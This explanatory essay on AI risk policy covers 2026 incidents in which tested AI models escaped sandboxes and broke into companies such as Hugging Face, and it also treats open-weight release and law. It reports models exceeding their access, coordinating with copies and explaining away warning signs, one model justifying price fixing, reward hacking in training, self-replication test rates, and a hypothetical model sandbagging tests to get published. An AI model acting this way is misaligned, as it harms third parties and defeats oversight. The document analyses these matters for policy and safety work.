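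OpenAI looks at least negligent. One of its teams saw forbidden internet access in late May, and in early July the models' activity caused an outage. OpenAI restarted the tests within days, because the people who handled the outage did not understand what the models had been doing. It already had monitoring software but had not used any on these tests. By its own estimate, the current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In OpenAI's favour, it had tested the sandbox beforehand, and the models escaped through flaws that nobody knew about.

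OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the models' behaviour. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May.

In the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google, the models showed less ingenuity and the human error was more basic. Nobody made sure that the test machines were offline. Anthropic did not discover its January case until August. Google's cases date from May, but TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the company kept them quiet for months. That delay was deliberate, even if the break-ins were honest mistakes. Google confirmed the cases in September, after the Wall Street Journal had investigated.

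Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta that such misconfigurations are "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". She asked who at the company could approve running a model with reduced safeguards. That is a better question than whether the model was malicious, because someone did approve running it that way. Saying that the incidents had no bad actor is true if "bad" means malicious, but misleading if it means that nobody was at fault.

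AI companies are unusual users when they test their models, since they ask for attacks and turn the safeguards off. Anthropic thinks models are unlikely to break into computer systems in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to do so in the same kind of test when it used the instructions and software that come with ChatGPT.

Ordinary users and companies can also cause harm through an AI agent without meaning to. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. A shopkeeper who had asked only for higher profits might not find out about the price fixing until a regulator contacted them. Google DeepMind's example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.

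Personal assistants add another danger because they read messages from strangers and from other people's assistants. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), compares the message board in the OpenAI case to email and shared documents. He thinks independently run personal assistants that use these channels have the ingredients for a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one machine to the next. Each owner might have done nothing more careless than connect an assistant to an inbox.

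### When competition makes people careless

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that both "misuse" and "accident" direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misused the technology or a system failed. They want people to also consider the earlier incentives that made the harm likely. After an avalanche, they write, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

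One historical example is the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

AI might affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. Deterrence depends on each country being confident that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. If AI makes hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, even a government that wants peace may feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. The resulting war could happen without any AI weapons. Byrnes described a more extreme case in his exchange with Krueger. Two countries' AI systems each try to win a war, as their generals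 want, and everyone dies in the crossfire. He would call this neither misuse nor an accident.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

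Competition helps explain why the engineers took that risk. But the crash does not fit the narrow definition of structural risk, in which a change in one party's behaviour makes little difference, because leaving the brake on would have prevented this death. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to show how incentives can lie behind what looks like a simple accident, and it is a good example of that. It also shows that one person's carelessness and a bad incentive can both contribute to the same event.

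Four leading developers had similar failures within a year, and three of them, Anthropic, Meta and Google, had used the same outside tester, Irregular. The Next Web (2026) therefore sees a single point of failure in how the industry tests its models. It includes OpenAI in this pattern, although OpenAI described the Hugging Face test as internal and did not mention Irregular in either of its posts. If Irregular's setup explains the other developers' failures, they are weaker evidence that competition was pushing companies to cut corners than failures with separate causes would be. They are better evidence that rivals should not all depend on one supplier.

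Anthropic's account of its own training is more direct evidence of haste. By spring 2026, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use, including some tasks that models could pass by cheating. The company suspects imperfect checking contributed to its incidents, because a model rewarded for cheating in training may learn to finish a task by any means.

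Anthropic wants governments and companies to agree on a way to slow down together, to prevent a race to the bottom on safety, but it does not say that its rivals forced it to work so fast. Anthropic's own freeze shows that one company can slow down alone. OpenAI also paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, at what it called significant cost. Competition makes such pauses expensive but not impossible, so a developer that skips them is still responsible for what follows.

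### Does alignment research forget about malicious people?

The alignment researcher Michele Campolo makes the opposite complaint. Much alignment research tries to keep AI systems under control by making them do what their designers want, but a would-be tyrant also wants an AI that reliably obeys. Campolo therefore argues that this research makes catastrophes from uncontrolled AI less likely but makes it easier for malicious people to cause one on purpose. Whether it does more good than harm depends partly on which danger is more likely. Campolo would like more research on AI that thinks critically about moral questions and develops its own values, since such a system might be less useful to someone with evil aims.

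In response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI is training its models to stay within their assigned task and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. These are sensible fixes, but a criminal running a team of AI agents would want them to behave the same way.

One reader replied that developers align models with their own wishes rather than every user's, which is why chatbots refuse many requests. This answer is reasonable for a closed model from a well-meaning company, but weaker for an open-weight model, which other people can retrain to follow their own wishes.

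The reader also pointed out that malicious people who build their own AI would leave out the moral reasoning. Campolo agreed that the proposal would not directly stop them, and hoped only that it would help them less than research on control does. Another difficulty is that if an AI's independent moral judgement turned out to be bad, people would want to be able to overrule it, which requires the kind of control Campolo worries about. The complaint is a good reason to consider how malicious people could use alignment research, but not to stop trying to keep AI under control.

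### What the "bad actors" framing is good for

People have practical reasons to concentrate on malicious users, because misuse is already common, at least in cybercrime. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' use of generative AI as reaching industrial scale. In September, SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reported that a group of AI agents had compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours, apparently for a criminal who wanted money. There are few known break-ins that nobody intended, by comparison.

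That comparison probably understates the unintended cases. Victims and police look for criminals, but Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search, and its first search missed one. Companies may also prefer not to announce their own mistakes.

Another advantage of the framing is that criminal law is well suited to people who mean harm. Most ordinary criminal statutes in the United States require proof that the defendant acted knowingly, according to Just Security. The basic British hacking offence requires intent to gain unauthorised access, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026). The law firm thinks the law may not cover companies that recklessly or negligently release a system that breaks into computers.

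Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that a company could face charges for recklessness under American law if it turned off a capable model's safeguards but left the model some connection to the internet. But the clause they rely on applies to someone who intentionally enters a computer without permission and then recklessly damages it, and OpenAI did not intend to enter Hugging Face's computers. They also cite a conviction, upheld in 1991, of a man who created a program that copied itself across many networks and caused damage without further direction. But he had designed the program to spread to other people's machines. No court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

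A civil claim for compensation does not always require proof of intent. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes making anyone who deploys a model liable for its actions as if that person had taken them. OpenAI would then be liable as though OpenAI itself had hacked Hugging Face. For an open-weight model, whoever ran the model would be liable, not the developer who published it, unless lawmakers decided otherwise.

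Officials also find malicious users easier to understand and act against. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers illegally. Prosecutors know how to carry out such an order, but it is much harder to write one that addresses the conditions that lead to unintended harm.

The familiar language can mislead officials, though. Blunt Rochester's letter to Meta called the incidents at three companies "an alarming pattern of malicious behavior", although none of the companies had reported malice by anyone. Her practical questions about sandboxes, monitoring and who approved the tests suited the incidents much better.

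The "bad actors" framing works well for fraud and theft, because somebody chooses to commit these crimes and society can try to catch or deter them. It obscures cases in which an engineer who did not check a connection, or a manager who restarted a test too soon, could have prevented the harm. A background check on everyone with access to the models would have found nothing wrong. A ban on publishing weights would not have helped Hugging Face either, since OpenAI had never released the model that led the attack.

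## Does open release make loss of control and concentrated power more or less likely?

The same release can look reckless to someone who mainly fears misuse, because of what attackers gain from the download, and worthwhile to someone who mainly fears loss of control, if they expect it to help rather than hinder the people who must later control much stronger models. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has both worries and has tried to weigh them against each other.

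### A hundred thousand deaths a year

In spring 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, estimated that publishing the weights of models that really could help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than if only closed models with good safeguards had that ability.

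Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks the open models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. Taking 0.1% exactly gives

30,000,000 × 0.001 = 30,000 deaths a year

This is less than a third of his total. If every pandemic were the size of COVID-19, the extra chance would have to be 0.33% a year to produce 100,000 deaths, which is a generous reading of "somewhat more". Greenblatt doesn't show the rest of the calculation, but he mentions two things that could explain the difference. Pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, so a few exceptionally bad pandemics account for much of the average. One widely reported attack might also inspire others, as happens with mass shootings in the United States.

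A small chance of a much deadlier pandemic could account for about half of Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose the extra chance of a COVID-sized pandemic is 0.15% a year, which gives 45,000 expected deaths. An extra 1 in 18,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills a billion people would add the other 55,000. But nobody has evidence that could distinguish a chance of 1 in 18,000 from one of 1 in 200,000, so that half of the estimate may be little better than a guess. Greenblatt himself calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

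Luca Righetti's central estimates imply about 12,000 extra deaths a year if AI could coach many more people through the laboratory work, roughly an eighth of Greenblatt's figure. Righetti estimates a larger increase in the chance of an epidemic, about 0.85 percentage points, but the total is lower because Righetti's figures imply an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, compared with Greenblatt's 30 million.

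### What could be worth that many deaths?

Greenblatt values each death at $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage from a pandemic, so the annual cost is between $100 billion and $1 trillion. To offset this, publishing the weights would have to add 0.1% to 1% to GDP beyond what the same model would add as a closed service. He doubts that it would, so he would judge the release harmful if misuse were the only danger.

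He reaches the opposite conclusion because he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. Counting takeover and other causes, he expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. That is 16,000 times the number of deaths he expects open models to cause each year. On these estimates, a year of open release prevents more deaths than it causes if it reduces the later toll by more than one part in 16,000.

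Greenblatt thinks open release would probably make loss of control less likely. Researchers who have the weights can run safety experiments that closed services don't allow, such as studying a version that never refuses. Open models also let the public and politicians see what AI can do, which might help against other dangers, such as an AI-assisted coup. But outside researchers could also use these models to make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad.

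But such a small effect could easily go the other way. If open release made takeover more likely by one part in 16,000, it would double the harm instead of offsetting it, and no study could detect a change of that size. Greenblatt says he hasn't fully justified his view of the benefits, and that they would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. But that access depends on the company. For example, OpenAI reportedly put limits on METR and Redwood's analysis of the Hugging Face attack.

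A commenter on the post disputed the benefits, saying that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large R1 and V3 models. They mostly worked with much smaller ones, such as an 8-billion-weight model trained to imitate R1 and Alibaba's 32-billion-weight QwQ. If so, developers could publish small models and keep large ones closed with little harm to research. Small models would also become dangerous later than large ones, and a developer could remove biology from the small models' training data without losing many customers, since most customers prefer large models.

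One reply was that researchers did use a Llama model with 70 billion weights, that models of this size could come close to the frontier, and that people would probably move to somewhat larger ones. This is fair but partial, because it supports publishing medium-sized models more than publishing the largest. The 2026 incidents give a stronger reason to want large ones. A small model may be unable to coordinate with copies of itself or explain away warning signs during a long task, as some of the models in those incidents did, so researchers may be unable to study those behaviours in it.

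Other commenters thought Greenblatt had misjudged the harms. One doubted that terrorists try to maximise damage, since there are many simple ways to do great harm that nobody has used. Greenblatt agreed that potential bioterrorists are few, but replied that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify probabilities as low as his. Another suggested that a wave of attacks might leave governments less able to make good decisions about AI when they most needed to. A third described how the release itself could lead to AI takeover if a dangerous model deliberately did badly on its developer's tests, the developer published it, and copies then spread by themselves. Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths leaves out these last two risks because it includes only deaths from weapons.

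### Why he does not campaign for release

Greenblatt says publishing such a model would impose "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He therefore won't advocate it, and thinks effort is better spent on other causes. The people killed in an attack would not have agreed to the trade, and he would regard a company that published such a model as acting unilaterally and aggressively, unless an impartial body such as a well-informed citizens' assembly had made the decision.

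But he also thinks that people who mainly fear takeover should not campaign against release. Open models are popular, so a campaign would make enemies, and he thinks restricting release probably does more harm than good. He rejects the argument that an early ban would set a useful precedent for more dangerous models later. He would rather hold companies to the safety promises they have already made and press them to test their models properly. He also wants them to remove virology from the training data, which he guesses would cut the danger to a half or a third, and to support better screening of DNA orders. He thinks screening could remove most of the risk until models can help design new weapons.

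This position is coherent but hard to use as a rule, because a company that accepted his estimate would conclude that publishing was probably good for the world but that the company had no right to publish.

### Have models passed his limits?

Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can replicate and adapt autonomously. A model with the second ability could copy itself to new machines, find the resources to keep running and adjust when people try to stop it. He is less sure about a third threshold, the ability to speed up research on biological weapons.

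Closed models have probably reached Greenblatt's threshold for AI research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. The match with the threshold is inexact because METR's estimate covers overall model improvement, while the threshold concerns algorithms alone.

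There is less evidence that open models have reached the level METR described. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in his newsletter a test in which an AI agent had to measure how a material conducts and stores heat, using a simulator that might be wrong. He reports that when the simulator left out some of the real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings, and open-weight models failed even at higher settings. AI researchers also need to notice when their tools are wrong. If open models trailed in research by the four to seven months that AISI measured in hacking, one could reach that level in the first half of 2027.

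The evidence on replication is more worrying. In another test that Clark describes, an AI system found flaws in target machines about 80% of the time, exploited those flaws about 53% of the time and then copied itself successfully 88% of the time. Multiplied together, these rates give a full success rate of about 37%. But the testers supplied ready-made tools for the copying, and copying is only part of Greenblatt's limit, which also requires the system to survive once people notice it. The strongest open models also need many expensive chips, so a runaway copy could not run on a laptop.

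In biological weapons research, Anthropic's doubts about Claude Opus 4.6 and state programmes do not show that a model has passed the limit. Opus 4.6 is also a closed model.

Any check made on the day of release will also go out of date. Moonshot made K3 far better at hacking through further training, so a published model can be below all of Greenblatt's limits at first and above them a year later.

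Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts suggest that he saw some time left. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that AI systems could already match mediocre machine learning researchers, but that such researchers are not much help. He expected AI to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031. The interview's listed topics do not include open weights, so the 2025 post remains the guide to his view of them.

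He guessed in 2025 that large companies and governments would probably not want to publish models that could do such things, and that safety campaigners could therefore leave the problem alone. In July 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, told the World AI Conference that his country's AI industry would stay committed to open source and to spreading its technology abroad, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Xi could change course if open models became much more dangerous, but campaigners can no longer assume that such models will be kept closed.

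### Capable models without precautions

Most research on keeping AI under control assumes that whoever runs the system wants to control it. A company that fears its own model can watch what the model does, limit its access and shut it down. With an open model, thousands of people make these choices separately, and some will take no precautions. In April 2023, an anonymous developer set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It failed because the model was too weak, not because of any safeguard.

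*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026) argues, as its author first did in 2025, that nobody has a plan for open models running on other people's machines. Even if Anthropic learned to control Claude perfectly, that would do nothing about those models. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 465* that most policy ideas for AI safety rely on a small number of companies that can screen requests and check customers. He thinks models like Kimi K3 undermine that approach, though he also expects their spread to do a great deal of good.

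The usual answer is that stronger closed models will keep open ones in check. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, gave this answer when asked why the scenario left out open models. He imagined a minor laboratory in 2028 publishing a model as good as the best of early 2027. By then, he thought, governments and companies would have an "army of superintelligences", AI systems far more capable than any person. He expected that these systems would probably find any terrorists who used the open model and know how to limit the damage if they missed some.

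The essay replies that this amounts to worldwide surveillance, which few people in AI openly support and no single country could impose on the rest. It also objects that models can already help somewhat with biological weapons, while the superintelligences don't yet exist. These are strong objections. Kokotajlo's answer works only if the leading developers control their own superintelligences, and the developers' record in 2026 is not encouraging.

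In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander worries about AI takeover but is neutral about open weights. He argues that if closed developers solve the control problem, their lead of about six months will give them time to prepare for a dangerous open model. If they don't, he thinks open models will hardly be the main cause of disaster. In 2016, Alexander opposed OpenAI's original plan for openness because he expected AI to consist of clever algorithms, so that anyone with a copy could become a leading developer. Now people who download a model can use it but mostly lack the computing power to improve it.

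He also expects smaller attacks to give warning before misuse of open models becomes catastrophic. Governments rarely prepare for disasters but overreact once one happens, so he would save political effort for threats where responding after the first disaster would be too late. He counts AI takeover among these, because a superintelligence would hide its intentions until it could win. He doesn't include criminal hacking, because governments would ban open models long before the internet collapsed. He thinks the same is probably true of bioterrorism, since AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and an attack that killed two people would cause a panic.

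The main weakness, which Alexander acknowledges, is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI improves so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between those two points. Another weakness, which matters more for open models than for closed ones, is that a ban after the first attack stops later releases but leaves earlier models on people's disks. Waiting for a warning is safe only if the models already in circulation when it comes are not dangerous enough to cause the disaster.

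### The models nobody has published

People who fear takeover usually worry most about models that outsiders cannot download. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the urgent danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until nobody can contain them. According to the post, current open models are too weak to start this process, and smaller laboratories lack the computing power to do the necessary training and research with them anyway. The models that leading companies use internally are far ahead, and the post cites METR's November assessment as a sign that the gap is probably widening. The post calls for governments to stop frontier development and argues that they don't need to ban open weights.

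The author discloses that he works for a company that serves open-weight models, so the conclusion suits his employer. But the 2026 incidents support his conclusion, since OpenAI had never released the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

Open models can gain on closed ones in public tests while falling further behind the models companies keep internal, because the tests include only closed models that companies have chosen to sell. If the gap with internal models matters more for takeover, open release raises or lowers the risk less than its critics and supporters suppose. It would still affect the risk through safety research and by letting rivals learn any unpublished methods from the weights. Greenblatt opposes releases that reveal important new methods, though he notes that most AI companies leak their methods anyway.

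### A check on whom?

Many supporters of open weights are more afraid of the people who will own AI systems than of losing control of the systems themselves. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent power from becoming concentrated and treat the technology as a public good (*Media Monitor*, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes open models itself, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that they spread safety work, as well as development, among many people.

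Power over AI is already concentrated by some measures. Three providers handle roughly 88% of the requests that US companies' working products send to AI models through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). The article's author works for Reflection, which publishes open models, and the figure presumably excludes companies that run downloaded models on their own machines. Still, a business that rents its AI from one of three suppliers has to accept that supplier's prices and rules. Alexander compares the choice between owning and renting AI to the choice between being a free yeoman, who farms his own land, and being a corporate serf.

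Critics reply that whoever owns the most computing power still gains the most. Suppose each copy of a published model needs eight chips. A university with 80 chips can run ten copies, while a company with 800,000 can run 100,000. If each copy does the work of one researcher, the company gets 10,000 times as much research work from the same model.

Moonshot AI's open release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 ended its monopoly on the model, but the business went to other companies with data centres. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Soon after the weights were out, seven providers were offering K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price (Willison, 2026). Moonshot also kept some control through the licence, which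 requires hosting companies with revenue above $20 million over twelve months to make a separate agreement with it.

Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *The ATOM Report*, defends open models by arguing that critics wrongly assume anyone who downloads a model's weights can match its real-world performance without the computing power and tools to run it, according to 4o4-ai's summary. But if weights are of little use to an attacker without chips, they are also of little use to people trying to defend themselves against a company that has both.

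The limit affects some users more than others. A terrorist who wants instructions and help with failed experiments needs one copy for a few months, while a small country that wants to hold its own against a superpower's AI needs a great many running at once. Open weights may therefore give the terrorist nearly everything he wants and the small country only a little. They are much more useful as protection against dependence on a supplier than against domination by a stronger power. A hospital or a small business, for example, also needs few copies and mainly wants a supplier that cannot cut it off.

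Dario Amodei thinks the main danger is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful models than the United States has and uses them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls it "irrelevant" whether such models have open weights. He is right about a government's strongest model, which it could keep secret. But open weights matter for weaker governments, which can download models they could not build. *AI Researchers and Executives* says that authoritarian governments, including Russia's, already use open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi for surveillance. Open release can spread power among states without giving their citizens any more of it.

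Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so it isn't obvious whose power open release limits. Competition from these models limits what American companies can charge and which uses they can forbid. But anyone who downloads one relies on Chinese companies for the next version, and without one the model soon falls behind.

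In *An open letter to Dario* (2026), Jake Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, asks Amodei to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public, on the day they offer it. Gold expects this to slow the race at the frontier. Greenblatt speculates that open models might do so by reducing the largest companies' profits, and so the money they can invest. But the proposed law exempts internal models. A company that lost its profits from selling a model might keep its best one for itself, and then neither customers nor safety researchers would have access to it.

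## What rules apply to open-weight models, and what do governments and companies want?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights. The largest developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and in the EU they must also test their most powerful models. These rules mostly treat open and closed models alike. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which places fewer requirements on open models unless they are powerful.

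### The European exemption

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. A developer normally has to prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Developers of open models are exempt from both duties if they publish the weights and a description of the architecture under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data.

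The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls "systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the dangers it finds and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations:

operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × tokens of training text

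Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 has more weights, 671 billion, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on this model, so an open model could rival OpenAI's o1 and probably keep the exemption. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but its staff would first have to notice the danger.

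A model also loses the exemption if its licence is restrictive. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model does not count as open if some users need a separate commercial licence. Moonshot AI requires large hosting companies to make a separate agreement before they offer Kimi K3, so K3 probably does not qualify.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the Code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model, because open models are hard to monitor after release. Under a rule based on marginal risk, a company that signs the Code need not protect a model's weights from theft if somebody has already published a more capable model. This is sensible for a single company, but each strong open release weakens the security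 duties of companies with less capable models.

### California and New York

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. New York followed with the RAISE Act. The version its legislature first passed would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's.

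| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Main duty | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
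| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Neither law exempts open models or forbids publishing them. A company can comply by describing a model's risks honestly, and still release the weights. The thresholds also leave out many open models. The Llama model that exceeds the European threshold used less than half the computing needed to meet California's, and Z.ai's revenue was far below the $500 million threshold when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

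SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This addresses one problem that troubled Bengio and colleagues, because a developer cannot excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's, and the baseline for comparison does not rise with every release.

The two laws may not last. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to counter state regulation of AI, and members of Congress have since drafted bills to override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed in the House in June.

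### Federal policy before the summer of 2026

The federal government first considered in detail whether to restrict open-weight models under President Biden. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported that the evidence did not justify restrictions. It judged the models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. It also recommended that the government collect evidence, decide in advance which signs of danger to look for, and be ready to act on them.

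Trump rescinded Biden's main order on AI in January 2025 but kept the Biden administration's conclusion about open weights, though without much of its caution. His July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish open models, partly because those models might become global standards, but left the decision to developers.

Claude Mythos Preview made the Trump administration more worried about what AI models can do. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most advanced models for testing before release. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order relies on cooperation and cannot be read as creating a mandatory licence for publishing a model, which only Congress could impose.

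Ten days later the government used another power over closed models. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to let any foreigner use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that they stayed off for nearly three weeks. It attributes the order to a security vulnerability that the White House had flagged, though Anthropic disputed how serious the vulnerability was.

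Nobody could have done this to a model that people had already downloaded. The episode gives people who fear misuse a reason to prefer closed models, but it gives customers abroad a reason to avoid them. The British government began studying what would happen if the country lost access to American models, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*.

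### Who is liable when a stranger misuses a download?

If someone downloads a model, removes its refusals and uses it to steal from a bank's customers, that is a crime, and the victims can sue the thief. But the thief may never be caught or may have no money left, so they may prefer to sue the company that published the model. Courts have barely begun to decide such claims, so the ordinary law of negligence is the best guide.

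In the United States, victims of a crime committed with a model would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure led to their loss. A criminal's deliberate act often breaks that causal link, but not when the crime is the danger that made the conduct careless, as when a garage leaves the keys in its customers' cars overnight and one is stolen. A developer whose own tests had shown that a model could break into banks would struggle to argue that such a robbery was unforeseeable. This gives companies a reason not to test for dangers, as Narayanan and Kapoor observed, unless the law requires them to.

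Causation would be harder for the victims to prove. They would first have to find out which model the thief had used. The developer could then argue that the thief would have done just as well with another company's model, which might be true if several comparable models were available. This is the marginal-risk argument applied to liability, and it has the same weakness, because three companies with comparable models could each escape liability by pointing to the other two.

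In 2005, Congress protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, but AI developers have no such statute. Their licences give them only a little protection. A licence can forbid harmful uses and disclaim responsibility, but victims of misuse never agreed to it. It is also difficult to enforce against users. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

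From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. Individuals can claim for death, injury or damaged property without proving negligence, but they must prove that the product was defective. The maker of a defective product owes the same amount even if a criminal contributed to the harm. Nobody yet knows whether a court would call a model defective because people can remove its refusals.

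The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads a model is therefore exempt, but a company that sells a product containing the same model is responsible for that product. The case is less clear for a developer that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service.

American officials have considered making the host responsible instead. In 2025 they discussed an order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). US courts can reach an American hosting company more easily than a Chinese developer, but such an order would not cover attackers who run a model on their own machines.

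### Kimi K3 and the letters of July

The public dispute began when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. On 20 July Axios reported that the administration was again considering how to limit the use of Chinese models, and *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the options. The Commerce Department had looked at putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. Officials had also discussed government purchasing rules and cybersecurity warnings. Most of these measures would not have banned the models, but American companies that used or hosted open models still had reason to worry.

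Four days later, Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared with signatures from 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, IBM and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By early August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

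The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and they do not claim that models are neutral tools. The risks arise because a developer loses control of open weights and nobody can easily trace modified versions. The signatories argue that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability, and that many teams will find more flaws than a few. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

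The signatories ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which brings them closer to Andrew Ng's view that the law should govern uses of AI. That approach suits fraud much better than pandemics.

They also rely heavily on the history of open-source software. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and send everyone a correction, but nobody can read trillions of weights that way.

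Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He denied that the company had ever supported a ban on open models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that the proposed restrictions on American businesses using Chinese models would not stop attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

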